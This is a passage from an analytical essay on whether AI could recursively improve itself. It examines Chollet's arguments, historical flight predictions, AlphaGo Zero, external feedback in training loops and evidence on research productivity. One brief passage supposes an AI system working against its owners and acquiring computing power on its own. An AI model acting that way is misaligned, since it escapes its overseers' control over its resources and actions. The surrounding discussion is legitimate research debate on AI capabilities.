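| People who tried without anyone else's tools or ideas | 0 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The starting value hardly matters after ten billion failures, but it determines almost the whole answer after only 3,000, so 3,000 failures should change one's belief very little. The last row is empty because, as far as anyone knows, nobody has tried to build an AI that way.

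Even ten billion failures do not show that success is impossible. Under the original rule, after *n* failures, the chance that at least one of the next *m* trials succeeds is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1), so another ten billion trials would have about an even chance of producing a success.

Neither value of *n* answers the question, because the rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success. A Bronze Age farmer and a programmer in 2017 did not have the same chance of designing an AI. People looked at the night sky for thousands of years without discovering Jupiter's moons, but Galileo found them within months of building his first telescope. The earlier failures didn't show how hard the moons were to see with a telescope. Likewise, if nobody could have designed an AI before there were computers, we can't use the billions of lives before then to estimate the chance since.

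Davidson applies his method to the whole field of AI research, which he dates from 1956. He estimates the chance that it will produce programs that match people at virtually every cognitive task by the end of 2036, given that it had not done so by the end of 2020. The rule of succession gives 20 per cent if each calendar year counts as a trial. This falls to 4 per cent if the chance of success in the first year is set at one in 300. He also tries researcher-years and computing power as trials, and his central estimate is 8 per cent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 per cent. In his framework, anyone who puts the chance below about 5 per cent must have expected, before the research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

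These figures deliberately leave out everything people know about how AI works and how fast it is improving, so they are not a forecast for 2026. They show how little a few decades of failure can prove. A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objects that the "first trial" of a research programme is not clearly defined. Davidson grants that research is not literally a series of independent trials. The objection applies even more strongly to Chollet's argument, which counts every human life as a trial, whatever the person did with it.

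### Flying machines before 1903

Powered flight also lacked a precedent before 1903. An 1848 editorial in *Scientific American*, reprinted by JF Ptak Science Books, called flying machines and perpetual motion "very old and unfortunate acquaintances". Scientific American's *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* remarked that flying machines had often been judged possible in theory but had always failed in practice.

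In September 1901, the astronomer Simon Newcomb made an argument much like Chollet's in *Is the Airship Coming?* He wrote that the wonders of the past century gave no reason to expect success with "a wonder long sought and never found". He compared flight to squaring the circle, which mathematicians attempted for thousands of years before proving it impossible.

Newcomb also argued from physics that small flying machines have an advantage over large ones. If an engineer doubles every dimension of a machine, its weight rises eightfold but its wing area only fourfold. He therefore expected a watchmaker to build the first successful one, and expected it to carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought a machine that could carry a man would require a new metal or a new force. On 22 October 1903 he still thought the twentieth century might well find such forces, according to Today in Science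 History. Eight weeks later, Wilbur and Orville Wright made four powered flights at Kitty Hawk in a machine of wood, cloth and wire with a petrol engine. The longest lasted 57 seconds, according to the telegram Orville sent their father, which opens *The Achievement of Flight*.

Newcomb's scaling rule correctly describes a disadvantage of larger flying machines, but it doesn't set a limit on their size. Lift also rises with the square of speed, so the doubled machine can carry its own weight if it flies about 41 per cent faster.

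In the same month as Newcomb's article, Wilbur Wright, in *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, divided the problem into three parts. He considered the wings and the engine partly solved, which left balance and steering. Counting failed flying machines would not have revealed this progress, because a machine with good wings and poor steering still crashes. According to *The Wright Brothers*, the brothers then built a wind tunnel and ran thousands of tests on model wings. They had much the same brains as the people who had failed before them, but better tools and data.

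Flight shows that a long record of failure can end abruptly, but not that a mind can design a better mind, since perpetual motion had an equally long record of failure and is impossible. Crivello replies to Chollet that everything had never happened until it happened for the first time, and gives the example that nobody had run 100 metres in under 10 seconds until Usain Bolt did. (Jim Hines was the first, in 1968.) Crivello's general point is true, but one could use it equally well to defend perpetual motion.

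People could not tell from the failures alone that flight was possible and perpetual motion was not. Conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion, while birds showed that something heavier than air can fly. No known law of physics rules out minds more capable than ours. In *Until Its Time Comes*, the science-fiction writer Jetse de Vries describes the more than eight billion people alive as proofs of concept for consciousness, which he suspects is the main thing a machine would need to reach the human level. But nobody has yet seen one mind design a better one, so this step in Good's argument lacks the kind of evidence that birds gave for flight.

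### What "alone" means

Step 2 of Chollet's argument stays true if one replaces "an intelligence greater than itself" with "a jet airliner". Billions of people have lived, and none of them designed an airliner alone. Large teams of engineers do that, using wind tunnels, computers and a century of published results. Even the Wrights relied on earlier experimenters, and their mechanic, Charles Taylor, built the engine. Yet hardly anyone would infer from this that an AI could never design an airliner. The premise holds for every sufficiently complicated machine, so it is not evidence of anything special about intelligence.

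The word "alone" can also mean two things. In the strict sense, a person who works alone uses nothing that other people have made, including their language and mathematics. Step 2 is then certainly true, but it has no bearing on AI, because an AI system starts with a large part of what civilisation has written. In the loose sense, a person works alone if they have no colleagues but can use a library, computers and other people's research. An AI could be in that position, but then only the few thousand people who have worked on AI with modern tools count as trials, and most of them had colleagues. Chollet therefore has to switch between the two senses to get billions of trials that are relevant to machines.

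### From human designers to machines

Chollet thinks that civilisation may build superhuman AI, so he accepts that a group of less intelligent designers can produce a more intelligent machine. He denies only that this machine could then produce one more intelligent than itself.

The objection does reveal a weakness in Good's argument. Chalmers's version requires only that the machine be a better designer than any human. But if it took a civilisation to design the first machine, that machine could design a better one only by outperforming the civilisation or working as part of it.

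Working as part of civilisation seems the easier option for the machine. It would have the same libraries and laboratories as its makers, and they could run many copies of it. The copies would also have a working example to study, which the designers of the first machine lacked.

According to step 5, the machine would be in no better position than we are to design a better mind. Suppose that doing so with today's tools and no colleagues takes a level of ability D. The failures of individual researchers suggest that D is higher than the ability of the people who tried, but observations of one species cannot show how much higher. If D is slightly above the human range, the first superhuman AI may reach it, but if D is far above, many generations of AI may fall short.

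In his MIRI reply, Yudkowsky gives reasons to think that machines might be better placed than people to design a better mind. Natural selection did not shape people for building AI, but engineers could make a machine that specialises in programming, with a larger and faster brain and a direct connection to its own computing hardware. He asks why such a system would not achieve more than human civilisation. This question is not evidence that it would. But Chollet gives no separate reason for step 5 except his view that the environment holds back every mind, and the studies of gifted people are evidence against the strong form of that view.

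### Evolution, and training a mind

Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) describes evolution as an optimisation process that works relentlessly towards reproductive fitness. Evolution has no mind and no plan, yet it produced human minds, which are greater than any that existed before them. A maker therefore does not have to be as intelligent as the thing it makes.

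This does not contradict step 2, because evolution isn't a single brain. It worked by trial and error on enormous numbers of organisms over billions of years, which Chollet could fairly compare to the slow work of a civilisation. Our existence also does not show that the process was likely to succeed. Even if intelligent life arises on only one planet in a billion, everyone who wonders about its origins lives on a planet where it arose.

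Evolution is more informative about what designing a mind involves. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, or about six billion bits in total. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between 86 billion neurons. Identifying one of those neurons takes about 36 bits, so a list of where every connection leads would be about 600,000 times as long as the genome. The genome therefore cannot contain such a list, and instead contains instructions for growing a brain that then learns.

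AI developers work in a similar way. They write a learning procedure and choose the data, and training then sets the billions of numbers that determine what the model can do. In *Passing question about LLMs and the Tech Singularity*, Eric_the_Cerise's forum thread on Chiang's essay, one commenter points out that a language model has no source code in the relevant sense. The program around it mostly loads a very large array of numbers and does arithmetic with them. An AI that tidied up this program would not become more intelligent. To make a better successor, it would have to improve the model's architecture, the training method or the data.

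This difference weakens the intuition behind step 4, which is that a designer has to understand the finished product and a mind could hardly hold the complete plan of a greater mind. Someone who trains a system needs only a procedure that tends to produce better systems and a test for identifying them. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, reported in 1959 that his draughts program could learn to beat him within eight to ten hours of play. He used IBM's computers, though, and playing draughts is a very narrow kind of intelligence.

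A designer who trains a model still depends on civilisation, because large models require chips, electricity and a great deal of human writing, which no single mind could supply. A procedure that has produced one good system also may not lead to a better procedure. Chollet's claim that building AI takes a civilisation is therefore much easier to defend than his claim that a mind cannot produce its superior.

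### Ted Chiang's version

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a related argument in "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter" (*The New Yorker*, 2021), parts of which appear in skybrian's link post *Why computers won’t make themselves smarter* (2026). Chiang asks what would justify believing in an intelligence explosion, though he doesn't claim that one is impossible and doubts that anyone could prove it. He compares Good's argument to Anselm's ontological argument, which tries to prove God's existence from a definition of God. He argues that defining an ultraintelligent machine is likewise no reason to think that people can build one.

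Chiang then imagines recursive self-improvement in people. Someone with an IQ of 300 works out how to raise an IQ of 300 to 350, someone with an IQ of 350 solves the harder problem of reaching 400, and so on. If intelligence worked like this, the early steps should be easy, and people with IQs of 130 or 160 should be able to raise someone else's from 70 to 100. But they cannot do this or make animals more intelligent.

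This is better evidence than Chollet's count of brains, because doctors and teachers have tried to raise intelligence. They have had some success at the low end. Children born with phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder, usually develop a severe intellectual disability without treatment, but most develop normally if they start a special diet soon after birth. Average IQ scores also rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, although psychologists disagree about how much of this was a rise in intelligence. Neither case is a good model for an explosion, because the diet prevents damage but doesn't make a healthy child more intelligent, and no individual planned the rise in scores.

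More importantly, the example concerns changing an existing brain. Nobody can copy a person's brain, alter the copy, test it and discard it if it gets worse. AI developers can do all of this with a model, or start again with a new design. Our failure to improve adult brains is therefore weak evidence about building machines.

The blogger cowtrix, in *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, objects that steps of 50 IQ points make the idea sound harder than it is. If a person with an IQ of 300 could produce someone with 301, fifty such rounds would give the same result as one 50-point step. But this works only if every round succeeds, including the first, and the gains do not shrink.

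cowtrix has a stronger reply to Chiang's remarks about speed. Chiang supposes that a program as capable as an average programmer runs a hundred times faster for a year. He compares this to locking an average person in a room for a hundred years with a programming task, and he is sceptical of advocates who think an intelligent system has hidden "knobs" that someone could turn without understanding how it works. cowtrix answers that computing power is such a knob. Developers have repeatedly made models more capable by training them with more of it, although nobody fully understands the resulting networks. Chiang's locked room covers only the case where the same program thinks faster. A model trained with a hundred times the computing power is a different model, and usually a better one. The reply does not show that a machine could turn this knob for itself, since more computing power costs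 money and somebody has to build the hardware.

Chiang's other example is a program that does improve itself. A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions that a computer can run. Suppose a compiler produces fast programs but is itself slow. If a programmer uses it to compile its own code, the result is a fast compiler. Repeating the process doesn't make the compiler any faster, because the new compiler translates the code into the same instructions as the old one did.

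Yudkowsky's *Recursion, Magic* (2008) had already discussed this case and reached the same conclusion. It also considers a compiler that finds more optimisations when it runs faster, because it can search further before it must stop. Suppose that it finds improvements worth 20 per cent at its original speed, and proportionately more at higher speeds. As a multiple of the original, the speed after each round is then 1 + 0.2 × the previous speed. The gains over the original are 20 per cent, 24 per cent, 24.8 per cent and so on, and never exceed 25 per cent. If the factor were 1 or more, there would be no ceiling. *Sustained Strong Recursion* compares the ordinary self-compiling compiler to buying a single bond. By contrast, if an investor puts $100,000 into bonds at 5 per cent and reinvests four fifths of the interest, the capital grows by 4 per cent every year, because each gain helps to produce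 the next.

Yudkowsky also describes a program that could change far more about itself than a compiler can. In the 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, which used rules of thumb and could invent and revise them using other rules, which it could also revise. It began with a rule to investigate extreme cases and moved on to cases close to the extremes. EURISKO became champion of the war game Traveller without having played a human before. But its improvements led to fewer and fewer new ones, and it came to a halt even though Lenat helped by removing bad rules.

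EURISKO supports Chiang's view that the ability to rewrite oneself is not enough for an explosion. Yudkowsky agrees, and says EURISKO failed because it started far below human intelligence and changed its rules more or less blindly. A system that could do AI research could at least think of reasons why a change might help. EURISKO cannot show whether that would be enough for the improvements to continue.

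Chiang agrees with Chollet that recursive improvement takes place in civilisation as a whole but, unlike him, expects innovation to keep accelerating, which he calls a technological explosion. He thinks computers cannot produce one by themselves, because it takes people to use them, and the more people the better. De Vries agrees with most of this but denies that AI researchers are trying to build a program that improves in isolation. Search engines and neural networks constantly draw on what people write and do, and researchers and AI systems already work on improvements together. Such a partnership could repeatedly improve a civilisation's AI even if no program ever improved itself alone. Chiang would still say that people are doing the essential part, but this is true only as long as machines cannot take over the inventing as well.

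## How designing intelligence differs from other feats

Part of Chollet's case is that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world or solve the major outstanding problems. But Good's argument requires only that a machine can design a better machine. A specialist in AI design would be enough to sustain the cycle of improvement, so failures at other feats count against Good's argument only as far as those feats resemble designing intelligence.

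Taking over the world hardly resembles designing intelligence. A would-be ruler has to win over armies and officials while rivals resist, and most brilliant people never try. The careers of gifted people show that extra ability still helps near the top of the human range, but they are weak evidence about AI design in particular. So are machines' achievements at games, which advocates of the intelligence explosion argument like to cite.

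### What AI design requires

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), an essay by the company that makes the AI model Claude, divides the building of a leading model into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the computers and oversee the training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. Together they need four things:

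- Code, both for the model and for everything that trains and tests it.
- Computing power, to train models and run them.
- Experiments, because theory alone rarely tells anyone whether a change will help.
- Judgement, to choose problems, decide which results to trust and recognise a dead end.

Designing AI does not require a body, charm or public office, or waiting for patients to recover or crops to grow. It takes a lot of money for chips and electricity, but a system that works for an AI company can use the company's resources. A system that worked against its owners would have to get computers some other way, which would be much closer to the feats Chollet had in mind.

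Chollet also wrote that our brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. In his MIRI reply, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times as fast but who have only ordinary computers for their experiments. He guesses that they might make progress 50 times as fast, rather than 1,000, because their experiments would still be slow. If today's researchers instead got processors 1,000 times as fast, he would expect progress to speed up by a factor of five at most. Nobody has measured either number. Still, Chollet's statement implies that faster brains would make hardly any difference, which is hard to believe when so much of the work is thinking and programming.

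### The special-case challenge

Yudkowsky argues that Chollet's conclusions rest on two general rules. The first is that no single agent can get much further on a problem than a civilisation that has worked hard on it. The second is that the range of human ability shows the limits of what any mind can do. Both rules cover all problems, so one counterexample is enough to refute either, and Yudkowsky offers chess and Go.

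A critic can fall back on a narrower rule that applies to AI design but not to board games. Yudkowsky challenges the critic to say what makes AI design a special case and why anyone should believe it. This is a fair demand, but it doesn't justify assuming that AI design is like Go. Go disproves the broader rule, as penguins disprove the rule that all birds fly, but a counterexample doesn't show whether the rule holds in another case.

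### How AlphaGo Zero learned

Yudkowsky's counterexample from Go is AlphaGo Zero. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it learned from the rules alone:

1. A neural network looks at a position and gives a probability for each move, together with an estimate of the result between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win). At the start, the network's settings are random.
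2. Before each move, the program uses the network to explore possible continuations 1,600 times, which takes about 0.4 seconds. This search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess.
3. The program plays both sides until the game is over, and the rules determine who has won.
4. Training changes the network so that its probabilities come closer to those of the search, and its estimates closer to the actual results.
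5. The better network then guides the next searches, which become stronger in turn.

For each position, training reduces the quantity

(z − v)² − Σ π·log p

plus a small penalty that discourages overfitting. Here *z* is the result of the game and *v* the network's estimate of it, while π and *p* are the probabilities that the search and the network give to each move. If the network rated a position at +0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. If training raises the estimate to +0.6, the term falls to 0.16.

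DeepMind trained the program twice, the second time with a larger network:

| Training time | Games against itself | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 days | 4.9 million | The version that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 100–0 |
| About 40 days | 29 million | AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online | 89–11 |

In the first run, the program took 36 hours to overtake the version that had beaten Lee, which had trained for several months. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network to copy expert moves. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the self-taught network, but the self-taught network was the stronger player within 24 hours. The result of the game was therefore a better training target than agreement with experts.

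AlphaGo Zero refutes both rules that Yudkowsky attacks. However, seventeen people designed its network, search and training method and gave it the rules of Go, so it was not a mind working alone. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) described possible future uses on "structured problems" such as protein folding and the search for new materials.

### Doing a task and getting better at it

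In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years but doubted that runaway growth in their intelligence would follow. He considered one of his strongest arguments to be that advocates of the singularity confuse the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve that intelligence.

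Walsh applies this to Chalmers's claim that if people produced an AI by machine learning, they would probably soon be able to improve the learning algorithm. He questions the claim because a system may learn to understand texts or prove mathematical identities without being able to improve the algorithm by which it learned. Deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but this did not improve deep learning itself, and people had to work hard to improve that. People also find it much easier to get better at a particular task than at learning in general.

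Silver and colleagues report that in AlphaGo Zero, which came a year later, a newer type of network raised playing strength by more than 600 Elo points, and merging two networks into one added around 600 more. A player with a 600-point lead should win about 97 per cent of games. People made both improvements. After 29 million games the program could beat anyone at Go, but it could not have proposed either change. The distinction between designing intelligence and other feats protects Good's argument from Chollet's examples, because failing to rule the world is weak evidence of an inability to design AI. But winning at Go is also weak evidence of an ability to design AI, so the same distinction takes away much of the support that Yudkowsky draws from Go.

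Walsh's distinction does not refute Good, whose machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, because improving a learning algorithm is itself an intellectual activity. As Chalmers pointed out, an explosion needs only one ability that reinforces itself, not an endless series of abilities (designing AI, getting better at designing AI, and so on). A system that is good at improving training methods would have to produce successors that are even better at it, and Walsh shows that we cannot simply assume it will. A better training method could produce systems that are better at many things but no better at inventing training methods.

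Published replies to Walsh mostly address his other arguments. One of these is that thinking faster does not make a mind more intelligent, since a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) answers that a machine might also have more powerful mental representations than ours. The dog is also a poor comparison for Yudkowsky's accelerated researchers, who can already do the job. The review treats the distinction between doing and improving as a claim that self-improvement may be hard, which misses the point that the two may take different abilities. Yampolskiy's *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) replies to all six of Walsh's arguments. Yampolskiy had made similar arguments a year before Walsh, but leaned towards thinking that a singularity would happen.

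Walsh's remark that deep learning had not improved deep learning was fair in 2016 but is now partly out of date. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, calls Google's AlphaEvolve the clearest example so far of AI output that feeds back into AI development. AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose programs and tests them automatically. It found faster code for multiplying matrices, the calculation that neural networks do most, and better ways to schedule work in Google's data centres. These discoveries reduce the computing that AI development needs, but they don't give AI a better way of learning, so part of Walsh's objection still stands.

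### Why a loop needs a score from outside

Critics can give a more exact answer to the special-case challenge. In Go, the rules say who has won, and nothing the program believes can change the result. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, show what happens without such a referee. Let Q be the predictions of a model, and let its successor R learn only by imitating them. The successor's average loss is

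H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) is the uncertainty in the old model's own predictions, which the successor can't change. D(Q‖R) measures how far the successor's predictions, R, depart from Q. It is zero only when the two are identical, so the best possible successor is an exact copy.

Suppose a coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, but the old model assigns heads a probability of 70 per cent. A successor trained on the old model's output has an average loss of 0.88 bits if it also assigns 70 per cent, and 0.92 bits if it assigns the correct 80. The training therefore favours the successor that repeats the mistake. Something from outside has to correct it, such as real flips of the coin.

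The outside correction need not come from people, and its share of the training can shrink. Zenil and colleagues consider a model that mixes some share of the truth into its predictions in each round. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1 per cent of the original error remains after 99 rounds. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, about half of the error never goes away. Real training is much messier, but the calculation shows that a loop need not fail just because machines produce nearly all of its data, as long as enough correction keeps coming in. AlphaGo Zero, for example, produced all of its own games.

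Chen and colleagues rank the sources of feedback that AI systems can use to improve themselves. Proof checkers come first because they never accept a false proof. Tests and timers are next, then AI models acting as judges, and last a model's confidence in its own answers. Chen and colleagues observed that the systems that have improved themselves the most relied on sources near the top, although they call this a pattern and not a measured law. They also report an experiment in which models criticised and rewrote their own answers ten times without outside feedback. The amount of change between versions fell by 55 per cent, and the models mostly reworded what they had. Adding a single external check in the third round led them to make larger changes again.

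### A timer and a research direction

Some AI design work can be scored very well by an external measure, and some can hardly be scored at all. With each model release, Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The model rewrites part of the code, runs it, checks the time and tries again. Correctness checks stop it from saving time by leaving out necessary steps. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. It does not say how much faster a researcher could make the code in a month, so these figures do not show that people couldn't match the 52-fold speedup.

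Suppose the same company has enough computing power for one large project, and has to choose between giving its models a longer memory and training them on a new kind of data. Somebody first has to think of these options. Small trials help, but a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. If the company chooses memory, it will know some months later how good the resulting model is, but not how good the other one would have been. It may also discover that its tests no longer measure what it cares about.

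In hill-climbing, a system makes small changes and keeps those that raise its score. A system that tests each change with a five-minute run gets 2,016 scores in a week, but if it takes six months to find out whether a research direction works, getting that many results one at a time would take 1,008 years. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report that their agents managed the engineering but not the open questions. They write that agents can't "hill-climb" their way to forming a set of hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question, or recognising that it is time to start over.

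| Part of AI design | What supplies the score | Which task it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Making training code faster | A timer and correctness checks | Speeding up code |
| Repairing faults in software | Tests, which may miss some faults | Speeding up code |
| Tuning the settings of a training run | Errors on data held back from training | Speeding up code |
| Trying a new network design | Results on small models, which may not hold for large ones | Partly each |
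| Deciding what a test of intelligence should measure | People's judgement | Choosing a direction |
| Choosing problems and abandoning dead ends | People's judgement, and results that arrive much later | Choosing a direction |

People can often turn a research question into a scored task. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and devised the score, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

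So critics can name a relevant difference between AI design and Go, but it applies only to part of AI design, including some of the most important decisions. Anthropic argues that ideas which change the field arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Anthropic sells AI, so it has a commercial reason to hold this view, but much of the work in the table fits that description.

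### Whether machines can acquire the judgement

Salvaggio (2026) argues in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that machines' progress on scored tasks need not extend to tasks that aren't scored. Developers now train models by rewarding answers that a program can check, which explains much of the recent improvement in mathematics and code. Models can improve in this way without advancing in the other ways that self-improvement requires.

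Chen and colleagues divide the missing judgement into two abilities. The first is assessing someone else's proposal, which researchers can test. The benchmark SoundnessBench contains 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from conference papers, with the reviewers' scores for soundness. Twelve leading models were consistently too optimistic about the proposals. The second ability is deciding which questions are worth asking and noticing when one is no longer worth the effort. A system can keep making genuine gains on a score long after the score has stopped mattering. None of the signals that Chen and colleagues rank would reveal this, because they all measure success against a given goal.

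Human researchers have no timer for such decisions either. Yudkowsky observes that civilisation learned by a kind of self-play, since no aliens taught us. Failed experiments and collapsed bridges exposed its errors, but a machine with access to experiments could find its errors the same way. Human judgement is also a modest standard for a machine to meet. Kirgis and colleagues recall that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round of reviewing. The reviewers' scores in SoundnessBench are therefore an imperfect answer key.

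Judgement matters less when experiments are quick. Suppose one idea in a hundred works. If each trial takes an hour, someone who picks ideas at random needs 100 hours on average to find a good one. If each trial takes a month, the same search takes more than eight years on average, while a researcher whose ideas work one time in five needs five months. A machine with poor judgement could therefore still make progress wherever small, quick trials are a reliable guide, but it would need good judgement for large training runs.

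Some early evidence suggests that models' research judgement is improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed other Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each answer with what the researcher had done. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64 per cent. Anthropic chose moments where the researcher's decision left room for improvement, so the 64 per cent figure does not mean that the model has better judgement than the researchers. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative, although with 129 cases each figure is uncertain by eight or nine points either way, and the judge was itself a Claude model.

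## Whether science, which improves itself, speeds up

Even a machine with good research judgement might meet the same obstacles that slow human researchers down. Chollet's main empirical argument is that science has already tested this. Scientists make tools that help scientists, so if self-improvement led to an explosion, science should have exploded by now. In the interview clip AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he argues as follows:

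1. Science improves itself. It produced computers and the internet, and both speed science up.
2. It consumes exponentially growing resources, such as scientists, engineers and computing power.
3. Its output, measured by the scope and significance of the problems it solves, grows only linearly.
4. A self-improving AI would be a system of the same kind, so science is a good model for it.

Chollet measures scientific progress by its "temporal density of significance", roughly the total importance of the discoveries people make in a given period. If the density is flat, each decade adds as much as the one before, so the total rises in a straight line. He treats counts of papers and patents as measures of the inputs to science rather than its output, because they rise with the number of people who work in it.

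Chollet explains science's straight-line progress by "exponential friction". The founders of a field make the easy discoveries, and the next generation has to work harder for smaller ones. As the field grows, researchers spend more time keeping up with each other, newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute, and the remaining experiments need more expensive equipment. Chollet compares this to a device that measures its acceleration and fires its engine to accelerate further in proportion. Air resistance would hold the device to some top speed, and without air, another limit would take over.

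This example supports a ceiling on growth better than it supports linear growth. Suppose that the engine alone would make the speed grow at a continuous rate of 10 per cent a second, that drag rises with the square of speed, and that the two balance at 100 metres per second. Starting from 1 metre per second, the device reaches 6.9 metres per second after 20 seconds, compared with 7.4 in a vacuum. After 60 seconds it reaches 80, compared with 403. Its speed grows nearly exponentially at first, then levels off at a hundred times the starting speed. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about limits in his MIRI reply, where he notes that a supernova is not infinitely hot but is still too hot to survive in a fireproof suit.

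Progress is linear only if difficulty rises at just the rate that cancels the growth in resources. Chollet thinks this happens because the scientific community expects linear progress and adjusts its spending to maintain it. When people invest less, easy discoveries become available again and somebody makes them. But if he is right, the linear trend partly reflects how much people choose to invest, so it is weaker evidence of what would happen if investment grew faster. He presents the whole argument as an intuition, not a proof.

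### How scientists rank past discoveries

Chollet's evidence for a flat density is a survey that Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the physicist Michael Nielsen described in *The Atlantic* in November 2018. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Science is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck*, they asked scientists which of two Nobel-winning discoveries in their own field was more important, for example the neutron or the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang. In physics, 93 people from leading departments judged 1,370 pairs. Nanopolitan (2018) notes that Collison and Nielsen dated each discovery by the year it was made, not the year of the prize. A decade's score is the chance that a random discovery from it would be judged more important than one from another decade.

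The results differ by field, although Chollet says the graph is flat in every discipline. The economist Matt Clancy reports in *Science is getting harder* that physicists gave the highest marks to the 1910s to 1930s, and that the trend has been broadly downward since. UnHerd (2018) mentions a second good period in the 1960s. In chemistry and in medicine, the second half of the century was rated higher than the first, with no clear trend within it. None of the three fields shows the steady rise that an explosion of science would produce, so Chollet's broader point holds even though he misdescribes the graph.

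A larger problem with the survey is that Chollet's measure depends on how many important discoveries there are as well as how important each one is, but the Nobel committees award only about one prize per field each year. If physicists had made ten times as many great discoveries in the 1980s, most of the extra ones would never have entered the survey. Clancy's partial answer is that more scientists make more discoveries that could win, and the best of a larger pool should be better.

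How much the best discoveries improve as the total number grows depends on how importance varies. If importance followed a bell curve, the best of 100 discoveries would on average be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 would be 3.2. So even if science had not got any harder, a tenfold rise in the number of discoveries would improve the best ones only modestly. The lack of improvement since 1950 suggests that important discoveries have become harder to make, but it is a poor guide to how much harder.

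The survey also stops at the end of the 1980s. By 2018, only three physics discoveries made since 1990 had won a prize. Collison and Nielsen call this suggestive in itself, in a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018) quotes. Clancy finds the same delay between discovery and award across the science prizes. Before the 1970s, about 90 per cent of the prizewinning papers were less than twenty years old when they won, but by 2015 close to 50 per cent were. The committees may be working through a backlog before the discoverers die, but Clancy doubts that this is the whole explanation, because the committees still reward recent work quickly when they think it is important enough. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier won in 2020 for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, less than a decade after their main discoveries.

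### More researchers for the same progress

Economists can avoid asking anyone what is important by studying technologies whose progress can be measured. Bloom, Jones and colleagues did this for a range of industries, products and firms in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They treat the growth rate as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, which is the progress per unit of research effort. Almost everywhere, effort had risen a lot while productivity had fallen sharply.

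The paper's best-known case is computer chips. The number of transistors that fit on a chip has doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. Keeping up this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so research productivity has halved about every ten years. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) reports, from an earlier version of the paper, that research on crops had grown between 6-fold and 24-fold, depending on the measure, while soybean yields kept rising by about 1 per cent a year. It also reports that productivity per researcher across the American economy had fallen by a factor of about 25 over ninety years.

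Slate Star Codex asks whether it is fair to compare the percentage growth in transistors with the absolute number of researchers. The choice matters a great deal. The next table uses round numbers close to the real ones, with transistors doubling every two years and researchers every ten. The last two columns cover the two years after each date.

| Year | Transistors on a chip | Researchers | Transistors added per researcher | Doublings per 1,000 researchers |
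|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 32,000 | 2,000 | 16 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 1.02 million | 4,000 | 256 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 1.05 billion | 16,000 | 65,536 | 0.06 |

Over forty years of chip development, research productivity rose more than 65,000-fold if output is measured in transistors, but fell 16-fold if it is measured in doublings of the transistor count. In the growth equation dI/dt = k·I^p, the same record fits p = 1 if *I* is the number of transistors and p = 0 if *I* is the number of doublings.

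Michael Webb, one of the paper's authors, defended the use of percentages when people raised this at a conference. Someone who finds a material that makes transistors 5 per cent smaller along one dimension can fit 5 per cent more of them on a chip, whether it held a hundred before or a million. Because one discovery produces a percentage gain, percentages are the natural unit for counting discoveries. This is a good argument in the case of chips, but nobody has a comparable one for the significance of discoveries in physics or medicine.

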